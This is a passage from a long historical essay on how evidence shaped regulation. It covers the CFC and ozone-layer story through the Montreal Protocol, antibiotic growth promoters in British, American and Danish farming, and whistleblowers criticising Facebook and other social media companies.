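It helped that scientists could test the hypothesis long before anyone measured a loss of ozone. If Rowland and Molina were right, CFCs should build up in the lower air, become scarcer with height in the stratosphere as ultraviolet light broke them apart, and leave chlorine monoxide behind. Balloon flights in 1975 found CFC levels falling with height much as the theory required, and in 1976 the chemist James Anderson detected chlorine monoxide. Each result ruled out one way the prediction could have been wrong, though neither proved that the ozone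 layer had thinned.

One test nearly went against them. The two chemists had assumed that chlorine nitrate, a compound of chlorine, nitrogen and oxygen, would be too scarce to matter. In early 1976 they made some and found that it could survive long enough in the stratosphere to hold chlorine in a harmless form. The academy had to withdraw a report that was almost ready for April while scientists redid the calculations.

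Brooks blames Rowland for what followed. In his account, Rowland announced, before checking properly, that the earlier estimates of ozone loss had been 20 to 30 per cent too high, the *Observer* reported that the aerosol scare "may be over", and two months later Rowland found a mistake in his calculations. Brooks also says that defenders of CFCs raised the idea first, while Rowland and Molina say that they raised it themselves. The announcement may well have been hasty, but it set Rowland's own side back about six months, and a man trying to protect a campaign would have had good reason to keep quiet.

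The academy finally published two volumes in September 1976. One, on the chemistry, largely supported the hypothesis. The other, on policy, said that some regulation would almost certainly become necessary but that the government could wait up to two years for better data. Rowland summed up the pair as "yes" and "but". The *New York Times* reported that the academy wanted a curb on aerosols, while the *Washington Post* reported that it opposed a ban. Rowland was still relieved. For two years he, Molina and Cicerone had done most of the testifying to Congress and state legislatures, and now a respected body had told politicians that the science was sound.

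Aerosol sales fell before measurements had confirmed the prediction about CFCs. Molina remembered 30 or 40 spray cans in the average American home, so the warning was about something people could stop buying. Rowland's wife found 15 in their house and threw them all out. "15 down and 6 billion to go," he thought, referring to the number produced worldwide each year. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon passed a ban on CFC aerosols the same year.

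Switching was also cheap. Manufacturers could sell pump sprays or roll-ons, or use hydrocarbon gases such as butane, which catch fire easily but cost less than CFCs. When the industry argued that CFC sprays were exceptionally safe to use, Molina replied that he had never heard of anyone swallowing a roll-on deodorant.

Three federal agencies announced in October 1976 that they would act on CFCs, starting with warning labels, under laws that did not require them to wait for measured harm. The ban of March 1978 then ended most uses of CFCs in American sprays, although nobody had yet observed the harm it was meant to prevent. The United States used about half of the world's CFCs, and about two-thirds of that went into aerosols, so the ban applied to roughly a third of world consumption.

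### Why action stalled

Canada and the Scandinavian countries also restricted aerosols, but most other countries did not. Manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and electronics, and by the early 1980s growth in these uses was offsetting the reductions from the aerosol ban. The EPA proposed limits on these uses in 1980, but they had no substitute as simple as roll-on deodorant, and the Reagan administration did not pursue the proposal. DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes at about the same time.

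The scientific estimates also became less alarming. The table gives the academy's figures for the eventual loss of ozone if CFC emissions stayed at about their current rate.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 per cent (range 2 to 20) |
| 1979 | About 16 per cent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent |

The estimates changed because chemists kept remeasuring the rates of dozens of reactions and modellers began to include other gases. Carbon dioxide and methane were also rising, and in some models they offset part of the ozone loss or even increased ozone in the lower atmosphere. Rowland and Molina noticed that the academy's titles referred to the causes and effects of ozone "reduction" in 1982 and of ozone "changes" two years later.

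The last three figures all lay within the range the academy had given in 1976, and they depended on emissions staying level, which was looking less and less likely. But a politician who saw only those three figures could conclude that the problem was going away.

Statisticians had searched the world's ozone records every year since 1974 and found no loss. They had assumed any loss would be the same all year, so they focused mostly on summer, when ozone varies least.

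In 1975, when a colleague asked what could make the damage worse, Rowland suggested a reaction that the models left out, between hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. Both compounds hold chlorine in a harmless form, but by reacting they would release it in an active one. The next year he and Molina mixed the two gases and found that they had reacted by the time of the measurement, five minutes later. Their equipment could not show whether this had taken a second or the whole five minutes. In 1984 Rowland and Haruo Sato repeated the experiment with a faster instrument and found that the chlorine nitrate was gone within a second. When modellers added a reaction that fast, the predicted ozone loss rose from 4 per cent to 32 per cent. There was still no evidence that the reaction happened in the real atmosphere.

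### The hole over Antarctica

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They agreed to cooperate on research and left open the possibility of later controls, but set no limit on CFCs.

Two months later Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling steeply every southern spring. Their records went back to 1957. At first they had suspected their instruments, particularly because a NASA satellite was measuring ozone over the whole planet and they had heard of nothing unusual from its operators. NASA's software had flagged the very low readings and set them aside for checking because they were near the instrument's detection limit. When the NASA team returned to those readings, it found that the loss covered an area larger than the United States. By 1987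 about half of the ozone there was disappearing each October.

No model had predicted anything like it, and scientists disagreed about the cause. Chemists suspected chlorine, while many meteorologists thought that changing winds were bringing in air with little ozone. The industry used this disagreement to its advantage. In June 1986 Robert Orfeo, representing the CFC manufacturers, told a Senate hearing that more regulation was not justified. In May 1987 the *Atlantic Monthly* quoted a scientist who said that colleagues who had blamed CFCs had made "a very serious mistake".

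An expedition led by the American chemist Susan Solomon found chlorine monoxide over Antarctica in 1986 using ground-based instruments. The decisive test came in 1987, when an ER-2 research plane flew from southern Chile into the polar vortex, the ring of winds that encloses the coldest air. Anderson's chlorine monoxide detector cut out on the first two flights at about −85°C, a fault his team traced to a bad solder joint. On 23 August it worked and recorded high levels of chlorine monoxide but almost normal ozone, as the sun had barely begun to return. By 16 September, chlorine monoxide was still present and two-thirds of the ozone had gone.

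The mechanism turned out to involve the reaction Rowland had worried about in 1975, between chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride. In the extreme cold, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and the two compounds react quickly on the cloud surfaces and release active chlorine. Spring sunlight then sets off the destruction of ozone.

### What the negotiators knew in 1987

Governments in Montreal adopted a treaty to cut CFCs on 16 September 1987, the day of that flight, so the delegates could not have known the flight's result. This complicates the common story that the hole produced the treaty. Brooks tells this story and concludes that science needs a disaster to spur action. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues also write that wider regulation had to wait for the concrete evidence of the hole.

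Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* that the delegates had deliberately ignored the ozone hole because nobody could yet explain it. They had worked from models that predicted gradual, worldwide loss. The terms of the Montreal Protocol support him. It required rich countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but delegates who believed that CFCs had already destroyed half of the ozone over a continent would probably have demanded larger cuts.

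However, Benedick had a reason to present the treaty as an act of foresight, and newspapers widely reported the hole while he negotiated. At the Senate hearings of June 1986, John Chafee, a Republican who helped Benedick overcome opposition at home, spoke of a "very real possibility" that people had irreversibly damaged the atmosphere's ability to support life. The hole probably made politicians more willing to sign a treaty, while the models determined its terms. The treaty was still early in that it dealt with a worldwide ozone loss that statisticians had not yet found and a hole whose cause was still in dispute.

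Opponents in Washington had also damaged their own case. In 1987 Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, reportedly favoured sunglasses as protection against the extra ultraviolet light, and cartoonists responded by drawing elephants, lions and zebras in dark glasses.

### DuPont's reversal

In February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its 1974 promise and asked it to stop making CFCs. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in early March, saying the evidence did not show a need for drastic cuts.

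On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA's Robert Watson, announced that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. "We've found more than the smoking gun," said John Gille, one of its members. "We've found the corpse." Neil Harris, a student of Rowland's, had taken the long ozone record from Arosa in Switzerland and compared each month before and after 1970, instead of assuming the same change all year. He found that the loss was in winter. The panel had then found the same pattern at every long-running station north of 30 degrees latitude.

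Within about ten days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. It kept the promise it had made fourteen years earlier, but it also decided for itself when the evidence was good enough. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise on behalf of the leaded petrol industry in 1925. The important difference was that DuPont did not control the research, so it could not delay the answer indefinitely.

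Besides the evidence, commercial interest probably influenced DuPont. The treaty was already set to shrink the market for CFCs, and DuPont's laboratories gave the company a better chance than most of its competitors had of selling replacements.

### A treaty that could tighten

The first version of the Montreal Protocol would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up even at half the old rate of emissions. But the negotiators expected to revise it. The treaty requires expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Governments can then speed up cuts to substances already listed without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty, but adding substances takes a formal amendment.

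The delegates soon used both methods. In London in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs entirely, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to the end of 1995. Developing countries had longer, and richer members paid into a fund to help them switch. Revising the treaty was politically easier than adopting a strict one in 1987 would have been, because no government had to accept a total ban while the cause of the hole was uncertain. Revision also let negotiators correct their mistakes. Many of the substitutes, called HFCs, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments meeting in Kigali agreed to cut those as well.

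That system is still running. At a meeting in November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, and the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Some of the rest leaks from factories that use it up in making other products. The treaty exempts this use because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these emissions could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

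The ozone layer is healing slowly, as the long lifetimes of CFCs would suggest. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO)'s *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, sponsored by WMO and the UN Environment Programme, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept to their policies.

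One year's ozone hole is weak evidence about this trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades, with a maximum ozone deficit more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and said it would have been larger if chlorine had been at its peak level of 2000. The summary of the next international review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full volume is due at the end of the year. In November 2026 NOAA and NASA scientists still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century.

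## Surveillance and countries that acted first: antibiotics in farming

By the 1950s it was well established that bacteria could become resistant to antibiotics and that resistant infections killed hospital patients, but people disagreed about how much of this resistance came from farms. Settling the question required years of comparable samples from animals and people, which few governments collected.

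### From the feed trough to the hospital

An antibiotic kills sensitive bacteria and leaves more room for resistant ones. Even a dose too low to cure an infection can do this, because a small advantage builds up over many generations. Suppose there are *f* resistant bacteria for every sensitive one, and in each generation the drug lets the resistant ones multiply by a factor of 1 + *s* more than the others. After *n* generations the ratio is

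*f*(1 + *s*)ⁿ.

If one bacterium in a million is resistant at the start and resistance gives a 10 per cent advantage in each generation, resistant bacteria become as common as susceptible ones after about 145 generations. Gut bacteria can divide several times a day, so this could happen within weeks, and farmers fed growth promoters to their animals for months.

Most experts in the 1950s thought that bacteria passed resistance only to their own descendants. If they were right, resistant bacteria on a farm were a local problem that would fade once the farmer stopped using the drug. But Japanese research was showing that bacteria can also pass on resistance through plasmids, small pieces of DNA that one bacterium can copy to another, even one of a different species. A single plasmid may carry resistance to several drugs, so using any one of them favours resistance to all of them.

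Resistant bacteria reach people on meat, through contact with animals, and through manure that gets into soil and water. Most cause no illness at first. A person may carry them for months and fall ill only after an operation. In that time the bacteria can pass their genes to other bacteria in the gut, so the species that causes the infection may never have lived in a pig. The patient's own doctors may also have prescribed the same drug that was in the animals' feed. Investigators can therefore rarely trace a patient's illness to a particular farm's feed. They had a better chance with salmonella, which passes from animals to people and makes them ill directly, if someone had kept records of the strains in both.

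### Britain's "medical experiment"

Britain made penicillin prescription-only in 1947, partly to prevent resistance. When the government proposed to exempt animal feed, health officials objected that this would defeat the law's purpose. Kirchhelle found that Tom Dugdale, the agriculture minister, privately told the head of the National Farmers' Union in July 1953 that he considered the change a medical experiment. But the health minister, Iain Macleod, told Parliament that experts had advised there would be "no adverse effect whatever upon human beings", according to a history by a campaign group, the Alliance to Save Our Antibiotics, *"Swann song" for routine antibiotic use, 50 years on?* (2019).

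Raphael Braude, an animal nutritionist who supported the feeds, argued that if penicillin stopped working, doctors and vets could use other antibiotics.

The government did little to monitor the results of this experiment. It had no proper facilities for measuring antibiotics in feed or food, and inspectors checked only the shops that sold the drugs. But it had the Public Health Laboratory Service, a national network of laboratories that tracked infections. The service identified bacterial strains by phage typing, in which a laboratory exposes a sample to a standard set of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Each strain is vulnerable to some of these viruses and not others, so the pattern of infection helps identify it.

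Herbert Williams Smith, a veterinary researcher who had worked for the service, used this method on farms. In 1960 he reported that 67 per cent of pigs fed tetracycline, a widely used antibiotic, carried *Staphylococcus aureus* that resisted it. He also found these resistant bacteria in 14 per cent of 50 people who looked after chickens on medicated feed, and the resistant strains in people and animals were largely the same. He and a colleague had earlier struggled to find farms that did not use antibiotics, just as researchers had struggled to find people without lead in their blood.

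That year an official committee under Lord Netherthorpe, the former head of the farmers' union, began to review the feeds. Braude asked Williams Smith for conclusive evidence that resistant farm bacteria had harmed anyone, and Williams Smith admitted that he had none. In 1962 the committee recommended keeping the existing feeds and allowing them for calves as well. It conceded to its medical members that in future only antibiotics with no important medical use should become growth promoters.

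### Anderson and Type 29

E. S. Anderson ran the service's laboratory for gut bacteria. In 1965 he and the geneticist Naomi Datta reported that salmonella from people and a pig could pass drug resistance to other bacteria in the laboratory. He was also following a strain of salmonella called Type 29. Between November 1961 and April 1962 his laboratory examined 9 samples of it, none of them resistant to drugs. In the same months three years later it examined 800, of which 784 were resistant. Of these samples, 151 came from people and the rest from animals.

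The samples came from other laboratories rather than a random survey, so growing concern about the strain may have inflated the increase. But the investigators also traced most of the resistant outbreaks to one calf dealer in Sussex. Dairy farms were selling calves less than a week old, and traders moved them across the country in dirty conditions and dosed them with antibiotics. The Sussex dealer sold his calves with a six-week feeding kit containing many of the drugs that Type 29 resisted, and officials had no power to stop him. Many samples from people also resisted furazolidone, a drug that only vets used, which pointed strongly to an animal source. Six patients died in the outbreak.

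The government recalled the Netherthorpe committee, and Anderson told it that farmers should stop using antibiotics to promote growth or prevent disease, at least for a time. The agricultural members replied that most of the uses he described were already illegal without a vet's prescription, and so outside the committee's remit. They had a point. Growth promoters were not yet legal for calves, so type 29 had become resistant through veterinary medicines or illegal feeding, and its resistance was not direct evidence that the low doses allowed in pig and poultry feed were dangerous.

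Anderson also took his case to the press, where he was friendly with Anthony Tucker of the *Guardian* and Bernard Dixon of the *New Scientist*. Newspapers covered his findings widely. The committee finally recommended a wider inquiry, but the Agricultural Research Council blocked publication of the committee's report in January 1967. That October Dixon attacked the habit of asking experts for advice and then "pigeon-holing" it, and warned about resistant bacteria that caused diarrhoea in babies. Two months later such an outbreak killed 15 infants in hospitals around Middlesbrough.

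Nobody showed that those bacteria had come from a farm. Poor hospital hygiene had helped spread them, and Anderson himself wrote that their resistance could have arisen in either people or livestock. But the BBC had linked the deaths to farm antibiotics, and the ministries hurriedly agreed to set up the new inquiry.

They did not want Anderson on the committee. One agriculture official predicted that, with him as a member, people would call the committee biased if it agreed with him, and he would write a minority report if it did not. Anderson made it easier to exclude him by announcing that he would refuse to give evidence unless they appointed him. His director, James Howie, lost patience and stopped supporting him.

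### What the Swann committee restricted

The committee began work in July 1968 under Michael Swann, a molecular biologist. Its other members were three vets, two agriculturalists and two medical scientists. The Ministry of Health had kept human medicine, including doctors' own overuse of antibiotics, out of the inquiry.

The report of November 1969 accepted that resistant bacteria from treated animals had caused illness and death in the Type 29 outbreaks. The size of the danger was unknown, but the report rejected the "cry for more research" as a reason to delay action. It recommended allowing an antibiotic as a growth promoter only if it brought an economic benefit, had little or no use as a medicine and did not make medically useful drugs less effective. Penicillin and the tetracyclines failed this test, and Britain banned them as growth promoters from 1971.

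However, vets could still prescribe the same drugs at higher doses, even for healthy animals. The committee said it was "hard to find any excuse in logic or theory" for giving antibiotics to prevent disease where there was no infection. It also recognised that nobody could tell growth promotion from prevention by the dose, so the difference depended on "what is in the mind of the user". Yet it left the matter to vets' professional judgement.

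Vets earned a 50 per cent mark-up on the drugs they sold. Kirchhelle (2020), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, describes a 1956 prosecution in Yorkshire which revealed that farmers ordered prescription antibiotics by telephone or sent their sons to collect them, and that no vet inspected the herd.

Farmers switched to prescribed drugs or to growth promoters that the ban did not cover, and total use rose. The Swann committee estimated that British animals received 168 tonnes of antibiotics in 1967. The figure for 2016, which included pets, was about 337 tonnes. Farms also produced more meat by then, so the comparison does not show how much each animal received, but it does show that there was no lasting fall in total use.

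Britain also failed to check whether resistance had fallen. The government planned to test imported meat for resistant bacteria but dropped the scheme, which Anderson called "eyewash", after two years of debate. More than ten years after the report, the only reliable national monitoring of resistance was still the routine work on salmonella. American and Canadian officials visited Britain in 1974 to learn what the bans had achieved, but left without an answer.

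### The American critics and Jukes's defence

In 1970 Stanley Falkow, a young American microbiologist, called for limits on antibiotics in livestock in a lecture at the US Department of Agriculture's research centre in Maryland. By his own account, given decades later, the audience reacted as if he had dropped an atomic bomb, and someone took him aside to warn him that he was "dabbling with price of pork" (Schwartz, *The men who knew*). He spent the next year rereading the research in case he was wrong, and became more certain.

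Stuart Levy of Tufts University in Boston ran the best-known farm experiment, which Tattevin describes in *Landmark papers on the consequences of antibiotic use in farm animals*. Levy and his colleagues put a marked plasmid into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, and gave the bacteria to four chickens. They put two of these birds in a cage of 50 given feed with tetracycline, and the other two in a cage of 50 given ordinary feed. Two more cages, one on each feed, stood about 50 feet away. Tetracycline resistance spread in both cages given the drug, including the distant one, but in neither of the others. The team found the plasmid in two people, but only briefly.

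A second paper, published in September 1976, reported on the people living on the farm. Within a week of the change to medicated feed, almost all the chickens' gut bacteria were resistant to tetracycline. Resistance rose more slowly in the people. By six months, 31.3 per cent of the farm residents' weekly samples had more than 80 per cent resistant bacteria, compared with 6.8 per cent of the neighbours' samples.

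The study included only 11 people on the farm and 24 neighbours, according to *Antimicrobial drug use in food-producing animals and associated human health risks*, and repeated samples from the same person provide less evidence than samples from different people. Nobody fell ill. But Levy had started the exposure himself and observed the results, which removed much of the doubt about where the resistance came from. Six months after the farm stopped using the feed, the residents' levels of resistance had returned to those of their neighbours, according to *Unveiling the Impact of Antibiotics and Alternative Methods for Animal Husbandry*. This was also encouraging for anyone considering a ban, because Anderson had feared in 1965 that resistance might never die out.

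The best-known defender of antibiotic feeds was Thomas Jukes, who had discovered their effect on growth with Robert Stokstad at Lederle Laboratories, part of the drug company American Cyanamid. Looking for a cheap source of vitamin B12, they had fed chicks the mould-like organism that produces the antibiotic chlortetracycline, and the chicks grew faster than the vitamin could explain. *Chemical Cornucopia* (Kirchhelle, 2020) reports that when the company refused to give them more of the organism, they dug its factory waste out of the dump.

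Jukes told American microbiologists in 1972 that any serious problem would have appeared long before, and that a growing world population needed every method of producing more food. There was some evidence that the benefits lasted. The Office of Health Economics, a research body founded by British drug companies, reported American pig trials from 1949 to 1959 in its booklet *Antibiotics in Animal Husbandry* (1969). At the end, treated pigs still needed 0.11 pounds less feed than untreated pigs for each pound they gained, but the untreated pigs had been catching up in growth rate. The booklet also suggested that low doses might be "little more than a theoretical hazard" and that people were confusing them with the heavier dosing of calves.

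Jukes's argument from experience had the same weakness as the 1925 claim that no motorist had fallen ill from leaded petrol. Doctors would have seen resistant infections but could not have told which ones had begun on a farm.

### How the FDA's proposal stalled

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses animal drugs in the United States, had already tried once to restrict the feeds. In 1973 it told manufacturers to provide evidence that the feeds did not endanger people, as Heinzerling (2014) explains in *The FDA's Continuing Incapacity on Livestock Antibiotics*. This formally moved the burden of proof to the companies, but they could keep selling while they did the research. Although FDA scientists found gaps or faults in almost all of the 21 studies, the agency dropped its plan.

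Donald Kennedy, a Stanford biologist, became FDA commissioner in April 1977 and eleven days later announced a new attempt to restrict antibiotics in animal feed. The FDA's *Subtherapeutic Antibacterial EIS* describes his proposals to ban penicillin from feed, ban low doses of tetracyclines wherever a substitute was available, and control which feed mills could receive the concentrated drugs.

American Cyanamid warned that a ban would cost consumers $2.1 billion a year and gave farmers instructions for writing to Congress. The FDA expected producers' costs to rise by only $65 million to $74 million. Much of the gap arose because the high industry estimates were based on farmers losing all antibiotic feeds or not adapting, while the FDA assumed that they would switch to other antibiotics. At informal hearings on the agency's plan to make the feeds prescription-only, 174 witnesses opposed the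 plan and 15 supported it.

Jamie Whitten, a Democrat from Mississippi, chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the FDA's budget, and he threatened to cut that budget if the agency went ahead. A former aide whom Schwartz quotes said that Kennedy's superior, Joseph Califano, feared Whitten would carry out the threat and perhaps cut other programmes too. Kennedy shelved the rules and later returned to Stanford. Whitten also had Congress block restrictions until he was satisfied that the feeds were dangerous. Mother Jones' *Chicken Farms Fueled a Massive Public Health Crisis* reports that he renewed this clause every year until he retired in 1995.

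In the meantime, Congress paid the National Academy of Sciences to study the question. In 1980 the academy concluded that the danger was neither proven nor disproven, and that no feasible study could measure the full effect of low doses of antibiotics in feed on human health. Congress responded by giving the FDA $1.5 million for a "definitive" study, which made protection depend on proof that the academy had just said was unobtainable.

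In 1984 government epidemiologists linked an outbreak of resistant salmonella in people to cattle that had eaten antibiotics, the kind of link that opponents of a ban had long demanded. An environmental group asked for an immediate suspension of the feeds, but the health secretary refused in 1985 because she did not consider the hazard imminent. The FDA had offered the companies formal hearings on the 1977 proposal, but more than 35 years later it had not held one (Heinzerling, 2013). The agency withdrew the proposal in 2011, after campaigners sued to make it act.

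Their opponents mainly bypassed these critics rather than punishing them, by controlling who sat on committees, what those committees could consider and whether agencies had the money to act. Anderson kept his laboratory, and Falkow and Levy had distinguished careers. Even after the warning about the price of pork, Falkow kept pressing for restrictions and became an adviser to Kennedy.

### Sweden and Denmark go first

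Sweden banned all antibiotic growth promoters in 1986, after its farmers' federation, worried about losing consumers' trust, asked for a ban. Diarrhoea worsened among newly weaned piglets, and for several years farmers used more prescribed antibiotics. They then reduced the problem with better housing, later weaning and changes in feed. When Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, a temporary exemption let it keep its ban. The other members had to review the evidence before the exemption ran out.

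Denmark supplied much of that evidence. Its farmers used avoparcin, a growth promoter that had passed the Swann test because doctors did not prescribe it. But avoparcin is chemically similar to vancomycin, which hospitals reserved for infections that other drugs could not cure, and bacteria that resist one usually resist the other. In 1994 Danish doctors used 24 kilograms of vancomycin, while Danish animals ate about 24,000 kilograms of avoparcin. After scientists found vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a type of gut bacteria, on farms that used avoparcin, Denmark banned the drug in May 1995.

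The same year, the government set up DANMAP, a programme that records antibiotic use and tests bacteria from healthy animals, food and people. Denmark could therefore measure what happened next, which Britain had not done after 1971. Vancomycin resistance in one common species of enterococcus in chickens fell from about 73 per cent in 1995 to 6 per cent in 2000. In pigs it stayed at about 20 per cent until farmers also stopped using another growth promoter, tylosin, in 1998. The genes for resistance to vancomycin and tylosin were on the same plasmid, so tylosin use had kept both common, as Anderson's work on Type 29 would have suggested.

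This showed that a ban could reduce resistant bacteria on farms, but not that fewer patients died, because few Danes had such infections. American hospitals had a serious problem with vancomycin-resistant enterococci even though the United States had never licensed avoparcin. The likely cause was heavy use of vancomycin in the hospitals.

Danish farmers gave up the remaining growth promoters between 1998 and the end of 1999. Opponents of bans point out that the amount of antibiotics vets prescribed for animals then rose from about 62 tonnes in 1999 to 94 tonnes in 2001, partly to treat diarrhoea in weaned piglets. Some of the replacements, such as tetracyclines, were more important to human medicine than the growth promoters had been.

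Despite this increase, total antibiotic use fell by more than half, from about 206 tonnes in 1994, when growth promoters made up 116 tonnes, to 94 in 2001. Denmark's pig production grew from 18.4 million in 1992 to 27.1 million in 2008, while antibiotic use per kilogram of pig fell by about half. Better breeding and management helped, so these figures do not prove that the ban cost nothing. A review for the World Health Organization put the cost at about one euro per pig.

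Denmark had also limited vets' profits from selling medicines, a step the Swann committee had not taken. Prescriptions fell sharply in the mid-1990s after that change.

### Europe and the United States follow

The European Union banned avoparcin in 1997 and four more growth promoters in 1998, including virginiamycin, and a European court later upheld the virginiamycin ban. Britain had resisted further restrictions for most of the 1980s and 1990s, but it supported these bans as its government tried to restore trust in farming after the "mad cow disease" crisis. The EU banned the last growth promoters in 2006. Kirchhelle argues that this completed the policy of the 1960s without correcting its main fault, since vets could still prescribe antibiotics at higher doses.

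The United States relied on drug companies to change voluntarily. In December 2013 the FDA asked them to remove growth promotion from the labels of medically important antibiotics and to put the use of these drugs in feed and water under veterinary supervision. All 26 companies agreed, and the changes took full effect in January 2017. The FDA's commissioner said the voluntary approach was much faster than fighting a separate legal case over each product.

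American sales of these drugs for food animals fell from a peak of about 9.7 million kilograms in 2015 to 5.6 million in 2017, but had risen to about 6.1 million by 2023. In 25 European countries, sales relative to the weight of livestock fell by 53 per cent between 2011 and 2022. Most of that fall came after the growth-promoter ban, as governments set targets and tightened control of prescriptions.

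American vets may still order medically important antibiotics to prevent disease in healthy herds. European law has banned routine use since January 2022 and severely restricts preventive treatment of groups of animals, a practice the Swann committee could find no excuse for in 1969.

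## Evidence held by the companies: critics of social media

Danish officials could sample pigs and chickens for antibiotic resistance, and Clair Patterson could go to sea to measure lead. Neither needed a manufacturer's permission. Nobody outside Facebook or TikTok can measure exposure to social media this way, because each user sees a different feed and only the company has the full record of what appeared in it and how long the user looked.

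### Research by permission

The companies can run experiments on a scale no university could match. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014). Users who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote slightly gloomier ones, a change of about one word in a thousand. The public was angrier about the secrecy than about the effect, and the outcry discouraged companies from publishing such work again.

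Outsiders who accept a company's data often cannot check it. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users. An Italian researcher had noticed the error only because the figures did not match one of the company's own reports. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

In the most ambitious collaboration, around the American election of 2020, outside academics planned experiments with Facebook and had the final say over the papers, but company staff handled the raw data. In one experiment, showing people posts in chronological order for three months, instead of letting an algorithm choose, made no detectable difference to their political polarisation. Michael Wagner, the independent observer appointed by the project, trusted the results. But he called his account *Independence by Permission* (2023) because the academics had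 to rely on company staff to tell them what data existed.

Facebook had also changed its algorithm while the experiment was running. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that emergency measures after the vote had reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in ordinary feeds. The experiment had therefore partly compared the new feed with a version of the old one that contained less untrustworthy news than usual. Social networks change faster than petrol did, so a study may describe a product that no longer exists by the time the study is published.

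### Early writers and a Google designer

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, argued in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) that social networks reduced people to entries in a database. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Alone Together* (2011) after interviewing hundreds of children and adults. She described teenagers anxious about their online image and parents who looked at their phones instead of their children.

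These early warnings rested on observation and argument, without measurements of how common the harm was. The critics also risked fairly little, since Turkle was a professor and Lanier worked for Microsoft, which did not depend on social networks. Their books sold well, and the usual reply was that older people had distrusted every new medium.

In February 2013 Tristan Harris, a young product manager at Google, criticised his employer in a presentation of more than 140 slides, which he sent to ten colleagues. He argued that a few designers were shaping how millions of people spent their attention and had a duty not to exploit them. The presentation spread to thousands of employees and reached the chief executive. Google gave Harris a new role studying the ethics of design, but he found that little changed in the products, and he left at the end of 2015 to campaign. Google seems not to have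 punished him, and the presentation contained no company secrets.

### Insiders with evidence

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, found that staff of the president of Honduras were using hundreds of fake pages to make him look popular. She reported this in 2018, and the company took almost a year to remove the pages. She found similar networks in other countries, often in her spare time. Facebook dismissed her in September 2020 for poor performance. She turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 because it required her to promise not to criticise the company. The next year she told her story to the *Guardian*. Facebook said it disagreed with her account of its priorities and had taken down more than 100 such networks.

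Frances Haugen resigned from Facebook in May 2021 and took copies of thousands of pages of internal documents. She had legal help and gave the documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Facebook said that the documents were stolen, that she had worked there for less than two years, and that she had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives, but it did not sue her.

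The best-known slide she disclosed read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems, that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers, and that on 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls affected said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These points were fair, and the research could not establish cause because it asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them. But the documents showed that Facebook's own researchers had concerns the company was not discussing in public. Facebook suspended its plans for a children's version of Instagram two weeks after the first articles.

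Arturo Béjar ran a safety team at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant in 2019, after his teenage daughter received unwanted sexual messages on Instagram. The company usually reported how rarely users saw posts that broke its rules. Béjar thought it should ask people about their experiences instead, since a message can distress a child without breaking a rule. In an internal survey, about 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. Béjar emailed these findings to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in October 2021. Two years later, he told a Senate subcommittee that Zuckerberg had not replied. The company, by then renamed Meta, said its staff worked on these problems every day and had built tools in response to such surveys.

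Of these critics, Sarah Wynn-Williams has faced the harshest consequences. She was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company dismissed her in 2017. In her memoir *Careless People* (2025), she accuses senior executives of cruelty and of courting the Chinese government. In March 2025, days after publication, Meta obtained an emergency order from a private arbitrator that barred her from promoting the book or criticising the company. The publisher could still sell it, and it became a bestseller. Meta says that it dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, that the book is full of false claims, and that she broke a promise she made in return for severance pay. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* puts that payment at $780,000. The order was preliminary, and the arbitrator could enforce her promise without deciding whether the book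 was true.

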